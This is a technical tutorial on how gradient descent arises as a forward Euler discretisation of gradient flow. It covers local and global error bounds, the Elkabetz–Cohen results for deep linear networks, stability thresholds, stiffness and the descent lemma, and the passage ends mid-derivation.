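# Gradient Flow and Gradient Descent: How Discretising One Differential Equation Gives Different Optimisation Algorithms

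## Gradient descent, gradient flow and the idea of a numerical scheme

Gradient descent is a method for finding a minimum of a function. From a starting point, it computes the direction in which the function falls most steeply, takes a step that way, and repeats from the new point. Neural networks learn by variants of this method, where the function measures the network's error on its training data and the steps adjust the network's parameters to reduce this error. Gradient flow is the continuous counterpart, a differential equation whose solution moves downhill along a smooth curve instead of in steps.

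Gradient descent is Euler's method, a general way to solve differential equations numerically, applied to gradient flow. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, calls this "more than an analogy", because known facts about Euler's method, such as its instability when the steps are too long, also hold for gradient descent.

### The loss, its gradient and its Hessian

Write f for the function to be minimised, the loss, and x for the list of numbers on which it depends, the parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f, one for each parameter. It gives the first-order effect of a small displacement v:

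f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v

Of all displacements of a fixed length, the one along −∇f(x) lowers the right-hand side the most, because the dot product of two vectors of given lengths is smallest when they point in opposite directions. Where the gradient is zero, no direction is downhill to first order. Such stationary points can be minima, maxima or saddle points.

The gradient changes from place to place, and the Hessian H(x), the square matrix of second derivatives, measures how fast. With it the approximation gains a second-order term:

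f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + ½ vᵀH(x)v

H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Moving a distance s along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ contributes ½λs² to the loss, so λ is called the curvature in that direction. The loss curves upwards where λ is positive and downwards where it is negative. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is called the sharpness. Where the curvature is large, the gradient at one point can be a poor approximation to the gradient even a short distance away, which causes most of the problems with long steps.

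### From the update rule to a differential equation

Gradient descent is the iteration

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k)

in which the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Subtract x_k from both sides and divide by η:

(x_{k+1} − x_k)/η = −∇f(x_k)

The left-hand side is a change of position divided by η. If η is a length of time, this is an average velocity. So put the iterates on a time axis, with x_k at time kη, and join neighbouring points by straight lines. The result is a path with corners, and on each segment a point travels at the constant velocity −∇f(x_k), fixed at the segment's start. Now let η shrink while the total time stays the same. The segments get shorter and more numerous, the velocity comes up to date more and more often, and the quotient on the left turns into a derivative:

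dx/dt = −∇f(x(t)), with x(0) = x_0

This is gradient flow. The argument is heuristic, but a classical theorem on Euler's method makes it rigorous and bounds the gap between the gradient descent path and the gradient flow curve.

Taking k steps of size η covers a flow time of t = kη. A hundred steps of size 0.01 and ten steps of size 0.1 both cover one unit of flow time, so both runs approximate the same point x(1) on the same curve. The run with shorter steps computes ten times as many gradients and, for small enough steps, lands nearer to x(1). If the step size varies, the flow time is the sum of the step sizes so far.

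Flow time is separate from wall-clock time, and its unit depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying f by ten makes the flow trace the same curve ten times as fast, and a gradient descent step of 0.01 on the new loss is identical to a step of 0.1 on the old one. No step size is therefore small in itself. Whether a step is short depends on the product ηλ, step size times curvature, which stays the same when f is multiplied by ten and η is divided by ten.

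### What holds along the flow

A differential equation can have no solution, or several. For gradient flow, the usual assumption that rules this out is that the gradient is locally Lipschitz, meaning that every point has a neighbourhood and a constant L such that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all x and z in that neighbourhood. Every loss with continuous second derivatives satisfies this condition. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, state the theorem that, under this condition, gradient flow has exactly one solution from each starting point, which either exists for all time or diverges to infinity in finite time.

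Both halves of the condition matter. The one-parameter loss f(x) = −⅔|x|^{3/2} has a gradient that is continuous but not Lipschitz at zero, and the flow started there has more than one solution, including x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t²/4. The loss f(x) = −x⁴/4 has a smooth gradient, yet the flow from x = 1 is 1/√(1 − 2t), which goes to infinity as t approaches ½. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), have kinks in their loss, so the theorem applies to them only between kinks.

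Because solutions of the gradient flow are unique, two different flow curves can never meet. A stationary point is itself a constant solution, so a flow that starts elsewhere can approach it but never reach it in finite time. Gradient descent, by contrast, can land on a minimum in a single step, or jump over it.

The most useful property of gradient flow takes one line to prove. By the chain rule,

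df/dt = ∇f(x)·dx/dt = −‖∇f(x)‖²

Along the gradient flow x′(t) = −∇f(x(t)), the loss changes at the rate d/dt f(x(t)) = −‖∇f(x(t))‖². This rate is never positive, so the loss never rises, and it falls strictly unless the flow is at a stationary point. Integrating from 0 to T gives f(x(T)) = f(x(0)) − ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇f(x(t))‖² dt, so the total drop in loss equals the integral of the squared gradient norm over time.

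This energy identity also shows that the flow cannot escape to infinity in finite time if f is bounded below, as most losses of practical interest are. Suppose f never goes below some value f*, such as f* = 0 for a sum of squared errors. The integral of ‖∇f‖² over time is then at most f(x(0)) − f*. Since ‖∇f‖ is the speed of the flow, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the distance covered up to time T by √(T(f(x(0)) − f*)), which is finite for every T.

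Gradient descent obeys the identity only approximately. Putting v = −η∇f(x_k) into the second-order expansion gives

f(x_{k+1}) ≈ f(x_k) − η‖∇f(x_k)‖² + ½η² ∇f(x_k)ᵀH∇f(x_k)

The middle term is the flow's decrease over a time η. The last term comes from taking a finite step, and it grows with the curvature and the square of η. When it exceeds the decrease, the loss goes up.

A falling loss does not mean that the flow finds the lowest point. García Trillos, Hosseini and Sanz-Alonso illustrate this in *From Optimization to Sampling Through Gradient Flows* with the double well f(x) = ⅜x⁴ − ¾x², which has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. The flow leads to 1 from any positive start and to −1 from any negative start, and it stays at 0 if it starts there. The two wells are equally deep. If the function is tilted slightly, one well becomes deeper, but a flow that starts in the shallower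 well still ends there. A function may also have no minimum. On f(x) = e^{−x}, the loss falls towards zero while x grows without limit.

### Forward and backward Euler

Solutions in closed form are rare, so in practice one follows a differential equation with a numerical scheme, a rule that replaces the continuous motion by a sequence of finite steps. (Discretisation and integrator are other words for the same thing.) Over one step of length η the exact flow satisfies

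x(t + η) = x(t) − ∫ ∇f(x(s)) ds, with s running from t to t + η

The integral depends on the very stretch of curve that is still unknown. The cheapest way out is to treat the gradient as constant over the step, and then one has to choose where to evaluate it. Forward Euler, also called explicit Euler, takes the slope at the current point:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k)

Backward Euler, or implicit Euler, takes it at the next point:

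x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_{k+1})

Applying forward Euler to gradient flow gives gradient descent. Everything on the right-hand side is known, so each step needs only one gradient evaluation. In backward Euler, the unknown x_{k+1} appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation, which is generally nonlinear and has as many unknowns as there are parameters. Hairer and Lubich, in *Numerical solution of ordinary differential equations*, describe the usual method, a Newton iteration that solves a linear system each time. For gradient flow, the equation can instead be solved by minimising f plus a penalty on distance from x_k, which is called the proximal step. The reason for the extra computation is that backward Euler remains stable at step sizes where forward Euler does not.

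Wanner (2010), in *Kepler, Newton and numerical analysis*, traces both formulas, the explicit and the implicit, to Leonhard Euler's *Institutiones Calculi Integralis* of 1768, and credits Augustin-Louis Cauchy with the first formal proof, in 1824, that Euler's method converges. Cauchy also proposed gradient descent, in a short note of 1847, *Méthode générale pour la résolution des systèmes d'équations simultanées*, as a way to solve systems of equations, with the orbits of heavenly bodies in mind. He justified it on the grounds that each step lowers f by η‖∇f‖² to first order. The note does not connect gradient descent with Euler's method. According to Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, the fuller paper that Cauchy promised seems never to have appeared.

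### A quadratic with a steep and a shallow direction

Take a loss with just two parameters, written here as x and y:

f(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²), started at (1, 1)

Its gradient is (20x, y). Its Hessian is the same everywhere, a diagonal matrix with entries 20 and 1, so the curvature is 20 along x and 1 along y, and the condition number κ, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, is 20. Gradient flow splits into two separate equations, dx/dt = −20x and dy/dt = −y, with the solution

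(x(t), y(t)) = (e^{−20t}, e^{−t})

The x-coordinate halves every 0.035 units of flow time and the y-coordinate every 0.69. Since e^{−20t} is the twentieth power of e^{−t}, the path is the curve x = y²⁰. It goes almost straight to the y-axis and then moves slowly along it towards the origin. The loss starts at 10.5 and falls 94 per cent to 0.59 by t = 0.1, with nearly all of the fall coming from the steep direction. The remaining loss decays at the slow rate set by the curvature of 1.

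The example generalises to any quadratic loss with its minimum at the origin. The flow acts separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian and multiplies that component by e^{−λt}, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, a smooth loss is close to such a quadratic.

The schemes reach different points after just one step from (1, 1). The entries below give the point (x, y) that each scheme reaches and the point that the exact flow reaches in the same flow time.

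| Step size η | Forward Euler | Exact flow | Backward Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.800, 0.990) | (0.819, 0.990) | (0.833, 0.990) |
| 0.05 | (0, 0.950) | (0.368, 0.951) | (0.500, 0.952) |
| 0.2 | (−3, 0.800) | (0.018, 0.819) | (0.200, 0.833) |

Along y, forward and backward Euler both stay close to the flow, with errors under 0.02 even at η = 0.2. Along x, forward Euler with η = 0.2 overshoots the minimum and lands three times as far away on the other side, which raises the loss from 10.5 to 90.3. Backward Euler lags behind the flow but moves toward the minimum at every step size.

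Over longer runs, the same steep direction prevents a few long steps from replacing many short ones. Both 100 steps of 0.01 and 10 steps of 0.1 cover one unit of flow time, and in y they finish at 0.366 and 0.349, compared with 0.368 for the flow. In x, the short steps reduce the error to almost zero. With η = 0.1, however, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2 = −1, so x alternates between 1 and −1 and is back at its starting value of 1 after ten steps. Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is called the stability threshold. For η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, equal to the curvature along x.

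### Two questions

Scieur, Roulet and colleagues (2017), in *Integration Methods and Accelerated Optimization Algorithms*, point out that numerical analysts want to approximate the whole curve accurately over a finite time, while optimisers want only its limit as t goes to infinity, using as few gradient evaluations as possible. A poor approximation of the flow can therefore be a good optimisation step. In the table, forward Euler with η = 0.05 misses the flow's x-coordinate by 0.368 but lands exactly on the minimising value of x.

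So it is not obvious in advance how useful the correspondence is, and there are two ways to find out. One is to keep the equation and replace forward Euler, which gives gradient descent, with other schemes, to see which optimisation algorithms they give and whether a more accurate or more stable scheme makes a better optimiser. The other is to keep gradient descent and test how well the equation describes it at the step sizes people use. Much of the theory of neural networks concerns gradient flow because it is much easier to analyse than gradient descent, but training takes finite steps. Elkabetz and Cohen describe how well the flow represents gradient descent as an open question in the theory of deep learning.

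## How closely gradient descent follows gradient flow as the step shrinks

Numerical analysts judge a scheme by two errors. The local error is the gap between the scheme and the solution curve after one step that starts exactly on the curve. The global error is the gap at a later time, after many steps. For gradient descent, the local error is easy to compute, but the global error is harder because each local error can grow or shrink over later steps, depending on the curvature of the loss along the way.

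### The error of a single step

Start the flow and gradient descent at the same point x. The flow sets off with velocity −∇f(x). Differentiating dx/dt = −∇f(x(t)) once more, with the chain rule, gives its acceleration:

d²x/dt² = −H dx/dt = H∇f(x)

A Taylor expansion of the flow over a time η is therefore

x(η) = x − η∇f(x) + (η²/2)H∇f(x) + terms of order η³

One step of gradient descent from x gives x − η∇f(x), which omits the gradient flow's next term, (η²/2)H∇f(x). This term is the local error to leading order. *Learning the identity* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a correction to the loss. *Learning by solving differential equations* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) ranks schemes by the power of η in their local error. A scheme has order p if its local error is of order η^{p+1}, so gradient descent is a first-order scheme.

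The error arises because gradient descent keeps its initial velocity for the whole step, while the flow slows down where the loss curves upwards and speeds up where it curves downwards. Gradient descent therefore goes too far in a valley and lags behind the flow on the way down from a ridge.

For the quadratic ½(20x² + y²), started at (1, 1), the leading term gives a one-step error of ½(20η)² along the steep direction. For η = 0.01 this estimate is 0.020, and the true error is 0.019. For η = 0.05 the estimate is 0.5 and the true error is 0.37, and for η = 0.2 they are 8 and 3.02. The estimate is reliable only while ηλ is well below 1, where λ is the curvature, here 20.

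### Adding up the errors

Reaching a fixed time T with step size η takes T/η steps. If each step adds an error proportional to η², the total error is proportional to (T/η)·η² = Tη, so halving the step size should halve it. This estimate holds as long as later steps do not enlarge the errors from earlier ones.

To check that, let e_k = x_k − x(kη) be the global error after k steps, and let τ_k be the local error of a step that starts on the flow at x(kη). Subtracting the flow from gradient descent gives

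e_{k+1} = (I − ηH̄_k)e_k − τ_k

where I is the identity matrix and H̄_k is the average of the Hessian over the straight line from x(kη) to x_k. Each step multiplies the old error by I − ηH̄_k and adds a new one.

Suppose that f is convex, that its gradient has Lipschitz constant L, and that η ≤ 1/L. The eigenvalues of H̄_k then lie between 0 and L, so those of I − ηH̄_k lie between 0 and 1, and an old error never grows. If G is the largest gradient norm along the flow, the flow moves at most G(s − kη) between times kη and s. Its gradient changes by at most L times that distance, and integrating over the step bounds the local error by ½LGη². Summing over T/η steps gives

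‖x_k − x(kη)‖ ≤ ½LGTη for all kη ≤ T

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves this bound for its classification loss, whose gradient norm never exceeds 1, so G does not appear in its version. A small change to the argument makes the bound grow with √T instead of T, which helps when T is large. The local error is also at most Lη times the distance the flow covers during the step, so the global error is at most Lη times the length of the flow's path. By the energy identity, that length is at most √(T(f(x_0) − f*)), where f* is a lower bound on the loss.

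For f(x) = ½x² started at x = 1, gradient flow reaches e^{−1} ≈ 0.3679 at time 1, and gradient descent with step size η reaches (1 − η)^{1/η} after 1/η steps.

| Step size η | Steps to time 1 | Gradient descent | Gap to the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.3660 | 0.0018 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.00018 |

Making the step ten times shorter cuts the gap by a factor of ten but takes ten times as many steps to cover the same time. The bound of η/2 overstates the largest gap by a factor of about 2.6, because on this loss later steps shrink earlier errors. The gap at time t is close to ½ηte^{−t}, which is largest at t = 1 and then shrinks as both paths approach the minimum.

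First-order accuracy depends on a Lipschitz gradient. *A New Complexity Result for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2025) studies strongly convex losses whose gradient changes, over short distances, by at most a constant times the distance to the power α, with α between 0 and 1. The error of forward Euler is then of order η^α. With α = ½, making the step 100 times smaller reduces the error bound only tenfold.

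### Negative curvature enters through an exponential

Neural network losses are not convex. To handle them, Elkabetz and Cohen took a theorem from Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner's standard textbook on differential equations and applied it to gradient descent, where its proof is short.

Join the iterates by straight lines, as before, and let e(t) be the vector from the flow to this broken path at time t. The broken path moves with velocity −∇f(x_k), where x_k is the last iterate, and not with the velocity −∇f that belongs to its current position. Since the path has moved at most Gη since x_k, the two velocities differ by at most LGη. Let m(t) be a number such that no eigenvalue of the Hessian near x(t) is below −m(t). Negative curvature then pushes the two paths apart at a rate of at most m(t)‖e‖, and the total is

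d‖e‖/dt ≤ m(t)‖e‖ + LGη

Grönwall's inequality, a standard lemma on differential inequalities of this form, turns it into a bound at time T:

‖e(T)‖ ≤ LGη ∫₀ᵀ exp(∫ₛᵀ m(r) dr) ds

The outer integral adds up the errors made at every time s. The exponential is the factor by which an error made at time s can grow before time T.

Elkabetz and Cohen state the result as a limit on the step size. Fix a time T and a tolerance ε, and draw a tube of radius ε around the flow's path up to time T. Let L and G be the largest absolute curvature and the largest gradient norm inside the tube, and let m(t) be valid throughout the ball of radius ε around x(t). If η is small enough that the right-hand side of the bound stays below ε at every time up to T, then gradient descent stays in the tube for the whole period. Conditions outside the tube don't matter, because if gradient descent left, its distance from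 the flow would equal ε at the moment of exit, but the bound holds up to that moment and puts the distance below ε. The theorem also allows the two paths to start at different points, and the initial gap then grows by the same exponential factor.

L and G appear in this bound only as multipliers, while m appears in an exponent. Cruder versions also put L in the exponent. For the loss ½(20x² + y²), they would allow errors to grow by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, by time 1, although no error on this loss grows when the steps are short. Using the lowest curvature in the exponent instead of the largest absolute curvature avoids this overestimate.

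Replacing m(t) by its worst value over the whole space turns the integral into a formula, and there are three cases.

| Loss | Value of the integral | Step that guarantees error below ε |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, all curvature at least μ > 0 | at most 1/μ | εμ/(LG) |
| Convex | T | ε/(LGT) |
| Non-convex, curvature down to −m | (e^{mT} − 1)/m | εm/(LG(e^{mT} − 1)) |

Under strong convexity, a single step size keeps gradient descent close to gradient flow for all time. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves that any two flow curves on such a loss approach each other, so old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added. The largest step size that keeps them close up to time T shrinks like 1/T under plain convexity and exponentially in T without convexity.

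The same pattern appears when the disturbance comes from the data instead of the step. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) compares two flows that start at the same point but train on data sets differing in one example. The bound on the gap between them stays constant over time for strongly convex losses, grows linearly for convex ones and grows exponentially for other losses. Swapping an example changes the velocity slightly at every moment, much as a finite step does.

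### Errors on a ridge

On the loss f(x) = −½x², which has negative curvature, both gradient flow and gradient descent move away from 0. Starting from x = 1, gradient descent reaches time 10 after 1,000 steps of size 0.01. By then the flow is at e¹⁰ = 22,026 and gradient descent is at 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ = 20,959, a gap of 1,067. Bringing the gap at time 10 below 1 requires a step of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 million steps. At time 20, the same accuracy requires a step of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly a hundred billion steps.

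The error is less serious than these figures make it look, because gradient descent is only behind and reaches 22,028 after five more steps. In one dimension there is a single path down the slope, so an error can only move gradient descent forward or back along it.

Sideways errors do more damage. On the double well ⅜x⁴ − ¾x², flows that start at 0.001 and −0.001, on either side of the ridge at 0, reach 0.99 and −0.99 by time 6 and end in different minima. With one parameter and a short step, gradient descent cannot cross this ridge. With two or more parameters, the ridge can be curved, and a flow that starts close to it bends the same way. Each gradient descent step follows a straight tangent to the flow, so the local error can carry the iterate across the ridge.

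Elkabetz and Cohen give an example showing that the exponential in their bound is sometimes necessary. The path first crosses a region where the curvature is −a in one coordinate and −a/2 in another. The two coordinates grow at different rates, so gradient descent leaves this region with a sideways error proportional to η. It then enters a region with curvature −a in both coordinates, where this error grows like e^{at}. If η is at least (10¹⁴/a)e^{−aT}ε, no iterate of gradient descent comes within ε of the flow's position at time T. The constant is so large that this restriction matters only once aT exceeds roughly 30.

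Orvieto and Lucchi, in *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* (2019), avoid the exponential by asking only whether gradient descent stays close to some flow curve, which may start at a slightly different point. Such a curve is said to shadow gradient descent. Near a saddle whose curvatures are all either above μ or below −γ, a flow curve stays within distance ε of gradient descent if the step is at most a multiple of ε that depends on μ, γ, L and the size of the gradients, but not on the number of steps. On f(x) = −½x², the flow that starts at 0.9515 instead of 1 meets gradient descent at time 10 and is never more than 39 away before then, whereas the flow that starts at 1 gets as far as 1,067 away.

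This is an improvement for describing typical behaviour, rather than behaviour from one particular starting point. However, the required gap around zero curvature limits its use for neural networks. In a network with linear or rectified linear units, scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so a minimum has directions of exactly zero curvature.

### Fixed time, then a small step

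All these convergence results fix T first and then let η shrink. They do not describe what happens when η stays fixed and the number of steps goes to infinity, which is closer to how people train networks. With η = 0.1, gradient descent on ½(20x² + y²) can alternate forever between x = 1 and x = −1. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to smaller steps. A long run at a fixed step also covers a long flow time, which makes the bounds weaker. For example, a hundred thousand steps of size 0.1 reach T = 10,000, where the convex bound ½LGTη equals 500LG, too large to be useful for most purposes.

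Convergence to a minimum therefore needs a separate argument about the flow. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) splits the total error of backward Euler into the gap between the iterate and the flow at the same time, and the flow's remaining distance to the minimum. Running for longer reduces the remaining distance, but without strong convexity it also loosens the bound on the gap, so the step has to shrink as the run gets longer.

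Another strategy is to prove the results for gradient descent directly, without comparing the two paths. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) proves its inequalities first for the flow and then, step by step, for gradient descent. Each one-step inequality is weaker than its flow counterpart by a factor of 1 − O(η/γ²), where γ is the margin, the width of the gap that separates the two classes of data. When the steps are summed, the loss in accuracy remains a small constant factor. This approach requires redoing the proof for each new problem, while the theorem of Elkabetz and Cohen extends any flow analysis that includes bounds on curvature to gradient descent.

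### Why paths through neural networks can be mild

Network losses look like a bad case for the curvature bound. Consider a network with three weights in a chain, trained to output 1 when the input is 1:

f(a, b, c) = ½(abc − 1)²

At a = b = 0 the loss is ½ for every value of c, but the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, so the curvature becomes arbitrarily negative as c grows. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that, under mild conditions, the curvature is also unbounded below for every fully connected network with at least three layers and linear or rectified linear units. A bound that uses a single m for the whole space therefore permits no positive step.

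However, the growth of errors depends on the curvature along the path. If the chain's three weights start at the same small value, they stay equal, and their common value w follows dw/dt = w²(1 − w³). The lowest curvature on this path is 5w⁴ − 2w while that is negative. It never falls below −0.70, and no curvature is negative once w reaches about 0.74. A flow that starts at w = 0.01 spends about 99 units of time in the region of negative curvature. A bound that uses the constant m = 0.70 for all of that time would let errors grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. Integrating the actual curvature gives a factor of about 3,300, because w is tiny and the loss nearly flat for most of that time.

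Elkabetz and Cohen show that this is typical of starts near zero. Write W for the product of all the weight matrices of a linear network with n layers, and φ(W) for the loss as a function of that product. At any point in parameter space, their lower bound on the curvature contains the norm of ∇φ(W) times the product of the norms of n − 2 layers. A few very large layers can make it enormous, even when W itself is moderate. But gradient flow from a start near zero keeps the layers balanced, so all of them have similar norms, close to ‖W‖^{1/n}. For every point on the path, up to a term that vanishes with the size of the start, this gives

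λ_min ≥ −(n − 1)·√min(d_in, d_out)·‖∇φ(W)‖·‖W‖^{1−2/n}

where λ_min is the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue, and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For the chain the right-hand side is −2w(1 − w³), slightly below the true value. Early in training W is small. Later, if training succeeds, ∇φ(W) goes to zero. Both ends of the path therefore have little negative curvature, and Elkabetz and Cohen call such paths "roughly convex".

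They derive similar curvature bounds for rectified linear units and convolutional networks, but the loss in these cases has kinks, and the bounds apply only in the regions between them. They know of no version of the underlying theorem that holds across kinks, so the bounds do not fully guarantee that gradient descent stays close to gradient flow.

The curvature bound may also explain the old observation that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, can lower the training loss even though it is meant to prevent overfitting. The penalty adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Elkabetz and Cohen propose that it helps by keeping gradient descent closer to the flow, but they did not test this.

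### A convergence guarantee for deep linear networks

Elkabetz and Cohen complete the argument for one class of networks. These are linear networks with n layers and a single output, trained with squared error on inputs transformed so that their second-moment matrix is the identity. The labels are scaled so that the optimal W has norm 1. The layers start exactly balanced, and their product W_0 has norm at most 0.2 and is neither zero nor pointing exactly away from the optimum.

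Elkabetz and Cohen first compute a time by which the flow's loss is close to its minimum, and they bound the integral of m(t) up to that time. Apart from a term that a thin enough tube makes negligible, this bound depends on ‖W_0‖ only through a logarithm, so errors grow by a factor polynomial in 1/‖W_0‖ rather than exponential in time. Their general theorem then gives a step size at which gradient descent stays near the flow until that time, and so also ends near the minimum. If the starting point is drawn from a continuous distribution and the network has more than one input, the excluded starting points have probability zero, so gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy with probability one. Elkabetz and Cohen believe that this was the first such guarantee for a network of three or more layers whose size does not depend on the data. They also extend it to starting points that are only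 nearly balanced.

The theorem permits only a tiny step size. With three layers, ‖W_0‖ = 0.2, a start perpendicular to the optimum and a target loss within 0.1 of the minimum, the formula gives a step of about 9 × 10⁻²³ and nearly 10²⁵ iterations. The number of iterations also grows exponentially with depth. Part of this may be unavoidable, because Elkabetz and Cohen cite a proof by Ohad Shamir that, under mild conditions, gradient descent on linear networks with one unit per layer needs exponentially many steps in the depth. They leave open whether that result carries over to their setting. The guarantee is more useful as a proof that results for the flow can transfer to gradient descent than as advice on how to choose η.

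### Steps of ordinary size

Elkabetz and Cohen then tested the agreement at a conventional step size, using small networks that classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The fully connected networks had three layers, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 outputs, and used either linear or rectified linear units. Elkabetz and Cohen trained the networks on 1,000 randomly chosen images with cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, starting with weights near zero and computing the gradient on all the images at every step.

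One experiment compared gradient descent at η = 0.001 with runs whose steps were 2, 5, 10 and 20 times shorter, matching each iterate of the original run to the shorter-step iterate at the same flow time. The loss curves barely changed, and the distance between the runs in parameter space was small compared with how far either had moved from the start. Convolutional networks with two convolutional and three linear layers behaved similarly, and changing the number of images made no noticeable difference.

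Comparing a run with a shorter-step run is a fair test, even though neither is the flow itself. If the global error is proportional to η, the gap between a run and one with a step 20 times shorter is 95 per cent of the first run's gap to the flow. The runs agreed at a step of 0.001, which is many orders of magnitude longer than the theorem allows, so the worst-case bound is far too pessimistic for these networks. However, the tests cover only small models, little data and a short step, and their results do not imply agreement for longer steps. In separate experiments with larger steps, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that gradient descent tracked the flow until the sharpness reached 2/η and left it shortly afterwards.

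## Stability: why forward steps must stay small

Those networks left the flow at a sharpness of 2/η, which marks a limit of stability. A scheme is stable if its errors stay bounded when it runs indefinitely at a fixed step size. Accuracy, meaning how closely a scheme follows the flow, improves gradually as the step gets shorter, whereas stability fails abruptly at a particular step size.

### The amplification factor

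Numerical analysts test a scheme on the simplest equation with a decaying solution, dx/dt = −λx with λ > 0. This is gradient flow on f(x) = ½λx². In a time η the exact solution shrinks by the factor e^{−ηλ}. Forward Euler gives

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηλx_k = (1 − ηλ)x_k

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, the amplification factor. After k steps, x_k = (1 − ηλ)^k x_0, which tends to zero exactly when |1 − ηλ| < 1, or equivalently 0 < ηλ < 2. On a quadratic with several parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent converges from every start only if η < 2/λ_max. Equivalently, the largest curvature, λ_max, must be below 2/η, which is called the stability threshold.

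The table runs gradient descent on ½(20x² + y²) from (1, 1) at three step sizes.

| Step size η | Factor along x | Factor along y | (x, y) after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 | (0.00001, 0.605) |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.91 | (0.00001, 0.009) |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 0.89 | (9,100, 0.003) |

Steps of 0.01 and 0.09 shrink |x| equally fast per step. The 0.09 step approximates the flow poorly along x because it flips the sign of x, while the flow multiplies x by e^{−1.8} = 0.165 in that time and never changes its sign. It is still a much better optimisation step than 0.01 because it also makes quick progress along y. Increasing the step slightly, to 0.11, makes the run diverge.

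When ηλ is between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − ηλ is positive, and the iterates decay smoothly as the flow does. At ηλ = 1, a single step lands on the minimum. Between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but its size is below 1, so each step jumps over the minimum and lands closer to it on the other side. A gradient flow in one dimension cannot cross the minimum, because the minimum is a stationary point. Above 2, each jump is longer than the one before. When λ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 at every step size, but the flow also moves away from the stationary point, so discretisation does not cause this growth.

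### Stiffness

If the same example starts at (0, 1), on the floor of the valley, the flow runs along the y-axis as e^{−t}, and gradient descent with η = 0.11 follows it to within about 0.02. A shorter step isn't needed for accuracy. But a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and reaches size 1 after about 200 steps. If the curvature along x were 2,000 instead of 20, the error would reach that size in seven steps.

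Numerical analysts call an equation stiff when it combines very fast and very slow directions in this way, so that stability rather than accuracy limits the size of an explicit step. The steep direction limits the step size long after it has stopped contributing to the motion, while the shallow direction determines how much flow time the run needs. The flow takes ln(1000) ≈ 6.9 units of time to shrink y by a factor of 1,000. Since each step must be shorter than 0.1, gradient descent needs roughly 69 steps.

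The best constant step on a quadratic is 2/(λ_max + μ). It makes the two extreme factors equal in size, ±(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number. Here the step is 0.095, the factors are ±0.905, and the thousandfold reduction takes 70 steps. With a curvature of 20,000 along x, the same reduction would take about 69,000 steps, although the flow would still need only 6.9 units of time. In general, shrinking the error to a fraction ε of its starting size takes about ½κ ln(1/ε) steps. Backward Euler has no such stability limit on its step size.

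### The descent lemma

On a loss that is not quadratic, the curvature can change in the middle of a step. The descent lemma deals with this by assuming an upper bound on it. Suppose that the gradient has Lipschitz constant L. Then for all x and v

f(x + v) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + ½L‖v‖²

To prove it, write f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v as the integral of (∇f(x + sv) − ∇f(x))·v over s from 0 to 1. The integrand is at most Ls‖v‖², which integrates to ½L‖v‖². Substituting v = −η∇f(x_k) gives

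f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − η(1 − ½ηL)‖∇f(x_k)‖²

So if η < 2/L, every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(x_k)‖²/(2L).

The lemma does not require convexity. If f never goes below f*, adding up the inequality over K steps of size 1/L shows that the smallest squared gradient norm over those steps is at most 2L(f(x_0) − f*)/K. Gradient descent therefore reaches points where the loss is nearly flat, though these may be near a saddle rather than a minimum. The lemma also does not imply that gradient descent stays near the flow, because for η between 1/L and 2/L the loss can fall at every step while the iterates jump from side to side.

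The bound L on the curvature has to hold at least on the line between x_k and x_{k+1}, and some losses have no bound that holds everywhere. For example, f(x) = ¼x⁴ has curvature 3x². Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηx², so with η = 0.1 it converges from any start with |x| below √20 ≈ 4.47 and diverges from any start beyond that, whereas the flow converges from any start. The loss can fall even when the curvature at the current point exceeds 2/η. At x = 3 the curvature is 27, above 2/η = 20, but the next iterate is 0.3 and the loss drops from 20 to 0.002. Close to a minimum the loss is nearly quadratic, and gradient descent cannot settle there if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, unless it lands exactly on the minimum. Neural networks often train for long periods with a sharpness close to 2/η.

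### Why a rate in continuous time carries no cost

It is tempting to judge optimisation methods by how fast their differential equations converge. For gradient flow on a strongly convex loss, with all curvature at least μ, the rate follows from the energy identity. Strong convexity implies f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ), so the gap δ(t) = f(x(t)) − f* satisfies dδ/dt ≤ −2μδ, and therefore

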